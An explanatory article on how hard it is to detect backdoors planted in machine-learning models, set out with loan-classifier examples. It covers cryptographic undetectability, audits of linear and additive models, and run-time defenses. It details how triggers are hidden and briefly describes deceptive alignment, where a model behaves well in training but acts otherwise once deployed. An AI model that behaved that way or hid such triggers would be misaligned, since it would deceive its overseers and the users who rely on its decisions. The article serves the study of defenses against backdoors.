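# How restricted a model class must be before hidden behaviors become detectable

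## What a hidden behavior is and what it means to detect one

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and the people who will use the model then test it on new ones. A model can pass these tests and still have a hidden behavior, which means it acts quite differently on a few inputs that no tester thinks to try. Whether an auditor can find a hidden behavior by reading the weights depends on the form of the model. Fast procedures exist for some forms, but cryptographers have proved that for others the task is as hard as breaking a cipher.

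*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that outsources the training of its loan classifier to a company called Snoogle. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications it has held back, so Snoogle can hardly get away with delivering an inaccurate classifier. But Snoogle can also add a mechanism that forces an approval whenever the last digits of the requested amount have a particular relation to the rest of the form, and then sell customers the digits they need.

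Suppose the forced approval occurs on one application in 2⁶⁰ (about 1.15 × 10¹⁸). Each random test then triggers it with probability p = 2⁻⁶⁰, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, or roughly e^(−pm). For a billion tests, pm is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance of seeing the behavior even once is below one in a billion. A 50% chance of seeing it would require about 8 × 10¹⁷ tests, or 25 years at a billion tests per second.

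If m tests all come back clean, then with 95% confidence the behavior affects fewer than about 3/m of all inputs. After a billion clean tests, a bank that receives a million applications a year could expect an accidental fault of this kind less than once in three centuries. This is excellent protection against accidents, but it doesn't protect against Snoogle's customers, because they don't draw their applications at random.

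The forced approvals can be this rare even though every customer can buy one, as Goldwasser and colleagues show with a simple checksum. The input is a long row of numbers divided into 60 groups, each with a secret bit that sets whether its count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The override fires only if every group meets its condition. A given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. Yet anyone who has the secret bits can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group, or 60 in all, which is a small change in an input of many thousands of numbers.

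### Classes, access and undetectability

A trigger is whatever switches the hidden behavior on, and it can be an input or a change to an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each, in which a tax authority buys its fraud screen from a company named Eve. Eve might keep a secret list of people whose filings always pass. Or Eve might sell tax evaders a way of abbreviating their street address that gets any filing through. Both are backdoors, because somebody put the behavior there on purpose and holds a secret that activates it.

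The model class is the set of all functions that a given form of model can express, together with the way each function is written down. Auditing depends on the written form because the same function can have one description that an auditor understands at a glance and another that nobody can make sense of. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at outputs, while one with white-box access sees the full description, including every weight.

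"Undetectable" can be defined with a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether an auditor receives an honestly trained model or one made with Snoogle's version of the training procedure, and the auditor must say which it is. The auditor's advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "Snoogle" when Snoogle made the model and the probability of answering "Snoogle" when the model is honest. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every polynomial-time auditor, this advantage shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c, where n is a security parameter such as the length of the secret key. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, and the white-box version gives Snoogle a much stronger guarantee.

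Statistical undetectability removes the limit on the auditor's running time. The measure is the total variation distance between the two populations of models, which equals the largest advantage any auditor could have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves this kind of undetectability for certain deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The distance is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and m = 100, that is on the order of 0.01, so an auditor with unlimited time would guess right about 50.5% of the time. Cryptographers usually require an advantage that vanishes much faster, and the paper gives an efficient test that detects a trace of the planting, though no test of any running time does appreciably better.

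### Four tasks that go under one name

People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean at least four different tasks. Model-level detection is deciding, from the model alone, whether it contains a hidden behavior. Trigger search is finding an input that produces the behavior. Run-time detection is deciding whether a particular input the model has just received is a trigger. Mitigation is making the behavior harmless, even if no one ever learns it was there. Proving that one of these tasks is impossible does not necessarily rule out the others.

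```
model(x):
    if H(x) == c:
        return the opposite of f(x)
    return f(x)
```

Here f is a loan classifier with no hidden behavior, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles an input of any length into, say, 256 bits. H takes microseconds to compute, but nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. Snoogle picks a secret application x*, computes c = H(x*), and stores c in the program.

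Model-level detection is trivial for an auditor who reads the program. If applications are much longer than 256 bits, almost every value of c is the hash of some application, so a trigger almost certainly exists, and the program's output on it differs from that of f. Trigger search is infeasible because the auditor would have to invert H, and blind trial would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Run-time detection requires one evaluation of H for each incoming application. The auditor can mitigate the behavior by deleting two lines of the program.

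With black-box access, by contrast, the bank will never find x* by chance, so it has no evidence of a backdoor and no lines to delete. It could still add a random few cents to every requested amount before it queries the model. The hash of the altered application would then no longer match c, while a few cents hardly ever change f's decision. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) propose overwriting the last positions of the input with random values, which is much the same defense, against a backdoor that looks for a secret code there. These defenses can fail if Snoogle learns of them. If it knows about the added cents, it can hash only the fields that the bank doesn't change.

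Trigger search is hopeless only if x* is hard to guess, so x* must contain real randomness. In November 2026 the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of an unpublished paper's title so that he could later prove he had known the title. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how Michael DeBono recovered it by having AI models propose plausible titles until one matched. If Snoogle had used a real customer's unaltered record as x*, the bank could find it the same way, by hashing every record in its customer file and checking for a match.

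An auditor with unlimited time can also face the reverse case, where trigger search is possible but model-level detection is not. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the secret is a vector that can be added to any input while barely changing the output, so two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The auditor can find such a vector by exhaustive search. But honestly drawn random matrices also contain such vectors, so finding one is not evidence that anybody planted it.

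*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on run-time detection rather than detection of the backdoored model, because the model can be undetectable. For a model with only two possible outputs, a perfect run-time detector is also a perfect mitigation, because the user can reverse the answer on every flagged input. Conversely, anyone who can compute the honest model's answer to an input can detect the trigger by comparing that answer with the actual one.

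Mitigation generally requires less than detection. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared it to hand sanitizer, since people can clean their hands without knowing that they are dirty. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues formalizes this idea by defining two kinds of mitigator. A global mitigator takes the suspect model and returns a whole clean one, while a local mitigator returns a clean answer for a single input. "Clean" means that the result is essentially what the user would have got from a source fixed in advance and independently of the supplier, whatever model the supplier handed over. The procedure must also take less computation than training a new model, since otherwise the user could simply replace the old one. The user has to trust only an assumption about the task itself, for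 instance that the true answers lie close to a linear function. The model's average accuracy must also be good, but the user can measure that with a modest sample.

### The cryptography, and what "as hard as" promises

The hash function H stands in for a one-way function. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but no efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, can find an input that f maps to f(x), except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of cryptography assumes they do.

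A digital signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a short code for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the code. Someone who has seen valid codes for many messages still cannot forge one for a new message. Cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function. The hash check above has a single trigger, so once somebody uses it in public, anyone can reuse it. Signatures avoid this by giving every input its own trigger, which lets Snoogle's business work for all its customers.

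A pseudorandom function is a function with a short secret key that an efficient observer without the key cannot tell from a table filled in by coin tosses, even after seeing its values at inputs the observer chooses. Knowing its values at a million inputs is therefore no practical help in predicting its value at the next one. This matters for auditing because a natural way to judge a suspicious answer is to infer from the model's other answers what it should have been. That inference can fail completely when the model class can express pseudorandom functions.

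The hardness results are all proofs by reduction, and the hash check is a fair example. To show that no efficient auditor can find the trigger, suppose one could. Take the hash y of a random unknown input, replace c with y in the program, and give the program to the auditor. Any trigger the auditor returns is an input whose hash is y. With a few extra lines of code, the auditor therefore inverts H at the same success rate and in practically the same time, which is the sense in which detection is "as hard as" inverting H. If H is one-way, no such auditor exists.

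The phrase is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, partly because it is conditional and the condition can turn out false. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found long-standing weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. A few days earlier, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in one. The assessment describes a new quantum algorithm that is far faster, as the problem grows, than anyone had expected, but only for lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured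 lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for those systems.

The white-box constructions of hidden behaviors that depend on lattices, including those of Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues, narrowly avoid the attack because they assume hardness for general lattices. The signature-based backdoor relies on an even weaker assumption, that some one-way function exists.

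Reductions show how the required computation grows with problem size, but they reveal little about any particular model. CIRG estimates that the new algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest version of the current encryption standards, which makes a dramatic theoretical advance useless in practice for now. Conversely, a problem that is hard in theory can be feasible at a particular size. If Snoogle had used a 60-bit hash, trigger search would count as "hard" under the theorem, but a few thousand machines each computing a billion hashes per second would finish it within days.

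A hardness theorem for a model class also shows only that some models resist audit, and that no single efficient procedure works for every model in the class.

### Why a smaller class might help

This last limitation makes restriction attractive, because perhaps one can choose a class that excludes the hard models. Restriction could work in two ways.

A restriction can limit what the class can express. For example, suppose the class contains only rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t". Two such rules with different thresholds disagree on every income in between, so no rule in the class differs from the honest one at only a single isolated income. Snoogle could shift the threshold by a cent and escape testing, but it could not add a secret trigger. Similarly, a class too simple to compute H cannot contain the hash check.

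Restricting a model class can also limit how a function is disguised. Lookup tables for 20-bit inputs can express every possible function, including one with a single altered answer, but each table has only about a million rows, so an auditor can read them all. Such tables become impractically large for inputs of any useful length. General programs, by contrast, can disguise a function. Snoogle can spread the hash check through thousands of lines until nobody recognizes it, and Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation, a cryptographic form of such scrambling, to defeat even run-time detection for circuits of polynomial size.

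A model with few layers is not necessarily legible. Goldwasser and colleagues hide a white-box undetectable backdoor in networks with one hidden layer by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

### Planted behavior and behavior that training produced

A hidden behavior could also arise without anyone planting it. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers an AI system that performs well during training because it reasons that it is in training, and acts otherwise when it finds clues that training is over. Those clues act as the trigger. Ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produced the model, so applying the theory means treating the training procedure as the adversary.

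Most of the theorems concern planted behavior, and not all of them apply equally well to behavior that arises by accident in training. A guarantee that holds for every model in a class covers both kinds. An impossibility proof is less informative about accidental behavior, because it shows that a clever adversary could hide something, not that training would. The Alignment Research Center thinks it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as exact as the cryptographic constructions, though it adds that trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand. Some positive results are also weaker for accidental behavior. The center's method for run-time detection relies on a trigger chosen at random, but a system that reasons about its situation does not choose its trigger at random. The method also trains new models on the suspect model's answers, and the new models may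 acquire the same fault.

The definition of undetectability compares Snoogle's models with honestly trained ones, so it fits badly when honest training is itself the source of the behavior and there is nothing to compare. The auditor then needs an independent account of what the model should do, or an input on which it goes wrong. However, a developer worried about its own model can watch the entire training run, whereas the bank receives only the finished model. The Alignment Research Center suggests that this information might make run-time detection feasible even when inspecting the model alone would reveal nothing, much as an auditor with the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the backdoor.

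## Linear, sparse linear and additive models

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b, the score is w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The bank approves a loan if the score is at least zero. Logistic regression is a linear model that also converts the score into a probability. An auditor who has the weights can calculate exactly how far any permitted change to the inputs can move the score.

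### From the weights to the worst input

Suppose someone can change each input to a linear model by at most ε. Changes δ₁, …, δₙ move the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term is at most ε|wᵢ|, reached when δᵢ is ε for a positive weight or −ε for a negative one. The terms are independent, so they can all reach their maximum at once, for a total change of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This total can be large even when ε is small. In a 784-pixel picture whose weights average 0.1 in absolute value, changing every pixel by 0.05 can move the score by 3.92.

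Suppose somebody may change only k inputs, but to any permitted value. If rᵢ is the distance between the lowest and highest values of input i, changing that input moves the score by at most |wᵢ|rᵢ. The auditor sorts these products and adds the k largest to get the largest possible change in the score. For a particular applicant, the auditor replaces rᵢ with the distance from the applicant's value to the more favorable end of the range. The same ranking gives the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse a decision, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding that number takes linear time.

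Suppose Snoogle, the dishonest supplier from the previous section, delivers this loan model with b = −1.1:

| Input | Range | Weight | Largest effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | 0–200 | 0.03 | 6.00 |
| Existing debt ($ thousands) | 0–100 | −0.04 | 4.00 |
| Years in current job | 0–40 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Missed payments | 0–10 | −0.50 | 5.00 |
| Requested amount (whole $ thousands) | 0–50 | −0.04 | 2.00 |
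| Cents in requested amount | 0–99 | 0.08 | 7.92 |

Cents have the largest effect in the model, although they have nothing to do with credit. Ordinary tests miss this because nearly everybody asks for a whole number of dollars, so the weight on cents is almost always multiplied by zero. The auditor can also read the trigger from the table. Any applicant who scores between −7.92 and 0 can get a loan by adding enough cents to the request. For example, an applicant with no job, no income, $60,000 of debt and five missed payments who asks for $45,000 scores −2.4 − 2.5 − 1.8 − 1.1 = −7.8. If the applicant asks for $45,000.99 instead, the score is 0.12 and the bank approves the loan.

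This calculation assumes exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) shows that rounding errors can be exploited to break supposedly exact guarantees even for linear classifiers, so a careful auditor leaves a small margin for rounding.

### Rare but easy to read

A linear model can also have a trigger that is far rarer than an odd number of cents. If the inputs are n yes/no answers, coded as 1 and 0, each with a weight of 1, and b = −n + ½, then the score is positive only if every answer is yes. The model therefore computes the logical AND of its inputs, approving one input in 2ⁿ and refusing the rest. With n = 60, the trigger is as rare as the forced approval in the previous section, so random tests will not find it. Snoogle can make any other pattern of answers the trigger by giving some of them a weight of −1 and adjusting b.

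An auditor who has the weights doesn't need to test any inputs. Answering yes wherever the weight is positive and no wherever it is negative gives the highest possible score, and if that score is positive, the auditor has found the trigger after 60 steps. A rare trigger is hard to find by sampling, but it is concealed only if it is hard to work out from the model's description. The hash check's trigger in the previous section is both rare and concealed, while the AND trigger is only rare.

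Such a trigger is harder to add to a model that also makes useful decisions, because linear effects are gradual. If 60 answers together add six points to a loan score, 30 of them add three, which would change the decisions for some applicants near the threshold. Snoogle avoids this problem by using inputs that hardly vary in the data, like the cents.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes this condition precise for backdoors planted through mislabeled training examples. Its "memorization capacity" counts how many separate sets of irrelevant inputs a class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true classifier on the data with probability 1. An attacker needs a capacity of at least one among the permitted triggers. Linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s when the data have d dimensions but occupy an s-dimensional subspace.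 If the data fill a convex region and the classifiers have no constant term, their capacity is zero and no backdoor of this kind exists. The AND trigger is consistent with this result because it changes the answer on a tiny but nonzero share of uniformly random inputs.

Backdoors planted through training data also leave traces in the weights. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on images of handwritten digits, some of which had a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the lower right corner. The weights grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, and they were high where the patch was. A strong enough penalty on large weights blocked the backdoor while accuracy on clean images stayed high. An attacker can try to leave less evidence in the training data by poisoning fewer examples, but *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) shows that,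 in a simplified linear setting, poisoning a quarter as many examples requires a trigger twice as strong.

Some questions about a linear model remain hard even when every weight is visible. Suppose 200 yes/no inputs have weights that are 60-digit integers, and one more input has a weight of ½. Snoogle can set the threshold so that this last input matters only when the others add up to one exact total. Finding a combination that reaches that total is the subset-sum problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses this kind of argument to prove that some questions about a linear classifier's overall behavior are hard. The harm is limited, since such a small weight can change the output only in cases that already lie almost exactly on the threshold. Rounding the weights to a few digits also makes the search easy, because a computer can then list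 all the possible totals.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces each straight line wᵢxᵢ with a curve. Its score is β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), where each function fⱼ depends on a single input. *DNAMite* (2024) points out that one simple plot per input describes such a model completely.

The audit works as before. Each input appears in only one term, so the highest possible score is β₀ plus the sum of the curves' highest values. The largest change in score from altering one input is the difference between the highest and lowest values of its curve, and the largest change from altering k inputs is the sum of the k largest differences.

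Curves allow more precise triggers than weights do. In Snoogle's linear model, 98 cents adds almost as much to the score as 99, but a curve can be flat everywhere except at 37 cents. Incomes up to $200,000, recorded to the cent, can take 20 million values, and a spike at one of them would be too thin to see on a plot. The auditor must therefore compute each curve's extremes.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows when the extremes are easy to compute. An auditor can find them with calculus when the terms are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and by trying every value when the inputs have few possible values. But when the terms are neural networks and the inputs are continuous or have very many possible values, it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most a given number of inputs can reverse a decision. The problem is hard even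 though each network takes only one number as input, because a number with 60 binary digits can encode 60 yes/no answers, which a deep network can unpack and combine.

Bassan and colleagues state the same hardness result for boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees. This is difficult to reconcile with the usual form of these terms, in which every tree splits a single input variable at fixed cut-offs. The sum is then a step function with at most one more step than there are cut-offs, so an auditor can check every step. The paper recommends sorting inputs into a modest number of bins before they reach the model, which makes neural terms easy to check too.

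A designer could instead require smooth curves, which cannot have narrow spikes but may also miss real jumps. On data from intensive care patients, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found a sharp anomaly in the effect of blood pressure that only the tree-based additive models captured.

Many additive models also contain terms for pairs of inputs. Adding up the extremes of all the terms then gives only an upper limit, because two terms that share an input may reach their extremes at different values of it. Bassan and colleagues leave open how such interactions affect the difficulty of their problems.

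### What sparsity adds

A sparse model has few nonzero weights, so a person can review every term and ask why it is there. The calculation can't replace this review because it ranks effects by size, whether or not they are legitimate. In the loan model, income and missed payments legitimately have large effects. If Snoogle had given the cents a weight of 0.03, their largest effect would be 2.97, only the fourth largest in the table, yet they could still get many otherwise refused applicants approved. A person would have to recognize that cents are irrelevant to a credit decision.

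But sparsity doesn't limit the size of any weight, and it can make a model easier to manipulate. In spam filters with 1,000 word features, *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) found that more evenly spread weights forced an attacker to change more words. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) notes that when the total amount of change is limited instead, the attacker can find the best attack by solving a linear program. Attackers and auditors can both solve such problems quickly with standard software.

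### Correlated and encoded inputs

Weights can mislead a reader when inputs are correlated. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a loan model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, which plainly discriminates. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third input. If taxes are always 0.4 times income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every genuine applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender now looks negligible. Anders and colleagues propose projecting the weights onto the directions in which the data vary, which here gives weights of about 0.9, 0.09 and 0.03.

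The disguise also creates a trigger, because understating taxes by 0.01 in the model's units raises the score by ten points. The worst-case calculation reveals this immediately, but only if the auditor includes forms with inconsistent entries. The auditor therefore needs the projected weights to understand decisions about ordinary applicants, and the raw weights to find out how an inconsistent form could change the score.

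A surprising weight can also have a harmless explanation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so an accurate model may have to give age a substantial weight to correct for it. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

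An objectionable effect may instead be spread over many unremarkable weights. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a tool that searches for fractions of the terms wᵢxᵢ whose sum correlates with a protected attribute, such as race, and strongly influences the output. It runs in under a second. In a model of violent crime in 1,994 US communities, a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs had a squared correlation of at least 0.85 with a measure of racial composition, compared with 0.73 for the best single input. A user can exempt a variable whose use is justified, but has to judge which variables qualify without the tool's help.

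Large models make this kind of judgment impractical. A computer can rank a million weights in about a second, but a person who spent ten seconds judging each one would need roughly 350 eight-hour days. If a model has a separate yes/no input for each taxpayer, a secret list of people whose filings always pass is visible as a set of large weights, but the auditor still has to know which taxpayers should have large weights.

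Encoding can also hide what an input means. Some spam filters hash millions of possible words into a fixed number of slots with one weight each, a method described in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009). Several words then share each weight, so a large weight doesn't identify the word that somebody meant to reward. It is still easy to find some string that activates the weight, since a million slots require only about a million random attempts. A longer hash makes this search infeasible. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) examined a phishing filter that stored its features as SHA-256 hashes, and could identify only the features that matched existing candidates.

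The audit fails if an opaque program computes the inputs. Suppose one input is the result of the hash check from the previous section, coded as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 100. The auditor sees that this input can force an approval but still cannot find an application that matches. The model is still linear in its inputs, but the code that computes them hides the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues backdoored networks of random cosine features that also end in a linear layer, and they hid the backdoor in the features that feed that layer.

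### Experiments with human and AI auditors

Seeing a model's weights doesn't always help people catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients. In the first experiment, those who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people. However, the participants were judging individual predictions and weren't asked to search the weights for a planted term.

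*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Nguyen and Baumler, 2023) found that explanations helped people notice direct bias against a protected group, but not bias that worked through an input correlated with the group.

Automated auditors have done well on large flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on stroke patients' records, including logistic regressions and additive models with boosted trees, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, where the effect of a risk factor had been reversed. This was the smallest of the planted reversals. A script written for these types of flaw found all 24.

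The AI auditor made an average of 1.5 reports per run on the logistic regressions and 22.5 on the additive models, including reports of planted flaws. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that could be checked failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was present but too small to count. The planted flaws were easier to find than a backdoor would be. For example, each underpredicted subgroup contained 6% to 13% of the training patients. Querying alone would not find a trigger as rare as the AND of 60 answers, but a short script that reads the weights would.

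## Decision trees and other classes that can be learned from examples

An auditor can't tell from a linear model's weights which effects are legitimate, but for some model classes the auditor can estimate what a model without the hidden behavior would output. If a modest number of examples almost determine a function in the class, the auditor can train a copy on the suspect model's outputs for random inputs, then compare the copy with the model on a suspicious input. A few thousand random inputs will almost certainly not include a trigger as rare as Snoogle's, so the copy won't learn the behavior it sets off. Christiano and colleagues based a theory of run-time detection on this idea and found that decision trees allow an even faster check.

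### A game with a random trigger

The theory uses a game between Snoogle, which knows the auditor's method in advance, and the auditor. All functions return 0 or 1.

1. Snoogle chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x*.
3. Snoogle chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
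4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The auditor sees the function's full description and can draw further random inputs, together with the function's answers to them.
5. The auditor accepts the input or flags it. The auditor wins by accepting the honest pair or flagging the backdoored one, and also wins if f* breaks the rules of step 3.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some auditing method wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever Snoogle does. Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of ½ is always achievable.

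In the loan example, Snoogle has to sell an approval to whichever customer walks in, and cannot pick one whose details suit its plans. Without this restriction, the auditor could not succeed in general, because Snoogle could take any two functions that differ on a rare input and call either of them the honest one.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others, with every n-bit input equally likely. Suppose Snoogle could choose both functions after seeing x*. It could pick the f that returns 1 on x*, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. These functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, and f* is wrong on x*, as the rules require, because it leaves out f's special case. Whichever way the coin lands, the auditor receives a function that returns 1 on one random input, plus an unrelated input on which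 the function almost certainly returns 0. The two cases look the same, so the auditor can only guess.

Under the actual rules, Snoogle must commit to f before the random x* is drawn. This x* is almost certainly not the one input on which f returns 1, so f(x*) is 0 and f* must return 1 there. The auditor can therefore win nearly every time by flagging any input on which the function returns 1.

### What an auditor with unlimited time can achieve

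How well the auditor can do depends on how rich the class is. The VC dimension measures this richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. Linear classifiers with n inputs and a constant term have a VC dimension of n + 1.

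For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or ½ if that is larger. The symbol Θ stands for a quantity that is proportional to dε up to constant factors. Their proof supplies the constants: the auditor can always achieve 1 − 15dε, and Snoogle can always hold the auditor to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, again with a floor of ½. For d = 1,000 this gives:

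| ε | Examples per relearning | Confidence the auditor can guarantee | Limit that Snoogle can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 20,000,000 | 99.985% | 99.9995% |
| 1 in a million | 200,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

Rare hidden behavior is therefore the easier kind to catch at run time, although it is the harder kind to find by testing.

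To impose the limit, Snoogle takes 1,000 points that the class can label in every way. It gives 999 of them a probability of ε each (or 1/999, if that is smaller) and gives the last point the remaining probability. It labels the 999 points by tossing coins, then creates f* by reversing the label of x*. The labels are still random after one is reversed, so the auditor learns nothing from the answers on the other points. The auditor can be sure of its verdict only when the input is the last point, which Snoogle never alters. When ε is one in a hundred, the 999 points use up all the probability, and the auditor can only guess.

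To check a suspicious input when ε is one in a million, the auditor records the suspect model's answers on 200,000 random inputs and uses only these examples to predict its answer on the suspicious one. A prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth errs on at most about 0.5% of inputs here. The auditor repeats the procedure with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions contradict the model's answer.

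Each sample contains 1/(5ε) examples, so it has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ. Most samples are therefore exactly what the honest function f would have produced, and the auditor can use them to estimate f(x*) despite having only f*. A larger sample would allow better predictions but would be more likely to include altered answers. With 2,000 rounds, the vote keeps the chance that contaminated samples cause a wrong verdict below one in 20,000. When ε is one in a hundred, the auditor can use only 20 examples per round, far too few to identify a function from a class this rich.

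This argument requires the trigger to be random. The prediction method is accurate on average over D, but it can still be wrong on particular inputs. It is probably accurate on x* only because x* was drawn at random from D before Snoogle tampered with anything.

Christiano and colleagues also give a second strategy, which needs no relearning. The auditor picks a random function h from the class and checks whether it agrees with the suspect model on the suspicious input. Functions that differ more from the model get less weight, with the weights falling exponentially at a rate m. Replacing f by f* changes the probability of picking any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), so if m is at most about 1/ε, Snoogle's alteration has little influence on the result. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the auditor can measure how much the functions it picks tend to differ from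 the suspect model, and may obtain a better guarantee for that model than the worst case for the class.

### From learning to defense

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so a real auditor can't use the theorem directly. But many classes have fast learning algorithms. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, produce an accurate copy of any function in the class from random labeled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs.

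Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of a lender that approves an application only if certain answers are yes and certain others are no. The learner doesn't know which answers matter, so it starts with a rule that requires both yes and no to every question, then deletes every requirement that any approved application fails to meet. With 60 questions there are 3⁶⁰ possible rules of this kind, but about 7,050 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence.

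Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The auditor uses the learning algorithm in place of the slow prediction method and votes as before. Just over 920 rounds are enough for 99% confidence.

Suppose, for example, that the honest model refuses everyone, and Snoogle's version uses the AND trigger from the previous section to approve only the one applicant whose 60 answers match x*. A sample of 7,050 random applications will almost certainly contain no approvals, so the learner deletes nothing. Its rule still requires both yes and no to every question, so it refuses everyone. When x* arrives, Snoogle's model approves it, the learned copy refuses it, and the auditor flags the application.

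Linear classifiers and parity functions are also efficiently learnable. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of certain answers are yes, and an auditor can recover it from examples by solving a system of linear equations. When inputs are uniform, Snoogle could not hide a behavior in a parity function anyway, because two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

The same reasoning can apply to the trigger itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who install a backdoor by efficient training on poisoned examples. The model learns the rule for recognizing triggers from those examples, so an auditor with similar examples can learn it too. The number of examples needed is roughly the VC dimension of the set of possible rules divided by the permitted error. But the auditor needs examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers,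 and ordinary applications will contain no triggers if the backdoor is rare. The result also doesn't cover suppliers who write the weights directly.

Defense doesn't require learnability, though. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ functions, each with its outputs listed in a different row of a huge table of random bits. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently, because the entries already seen don't help predict the rest. But any two rows differ in about half of their entries, so the class contains no f* close enough to f for Snoogle to use, and the auditor wins by accepting everything. In a less trivial version, each function's description specifies a row, one exceptional input and the output on that input. Snoogle can now plant a backdoor, but the auditor only has to check whether the input in question is the exceptional one.

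These classes are artificial, and the table is exponentially large. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table, though they know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

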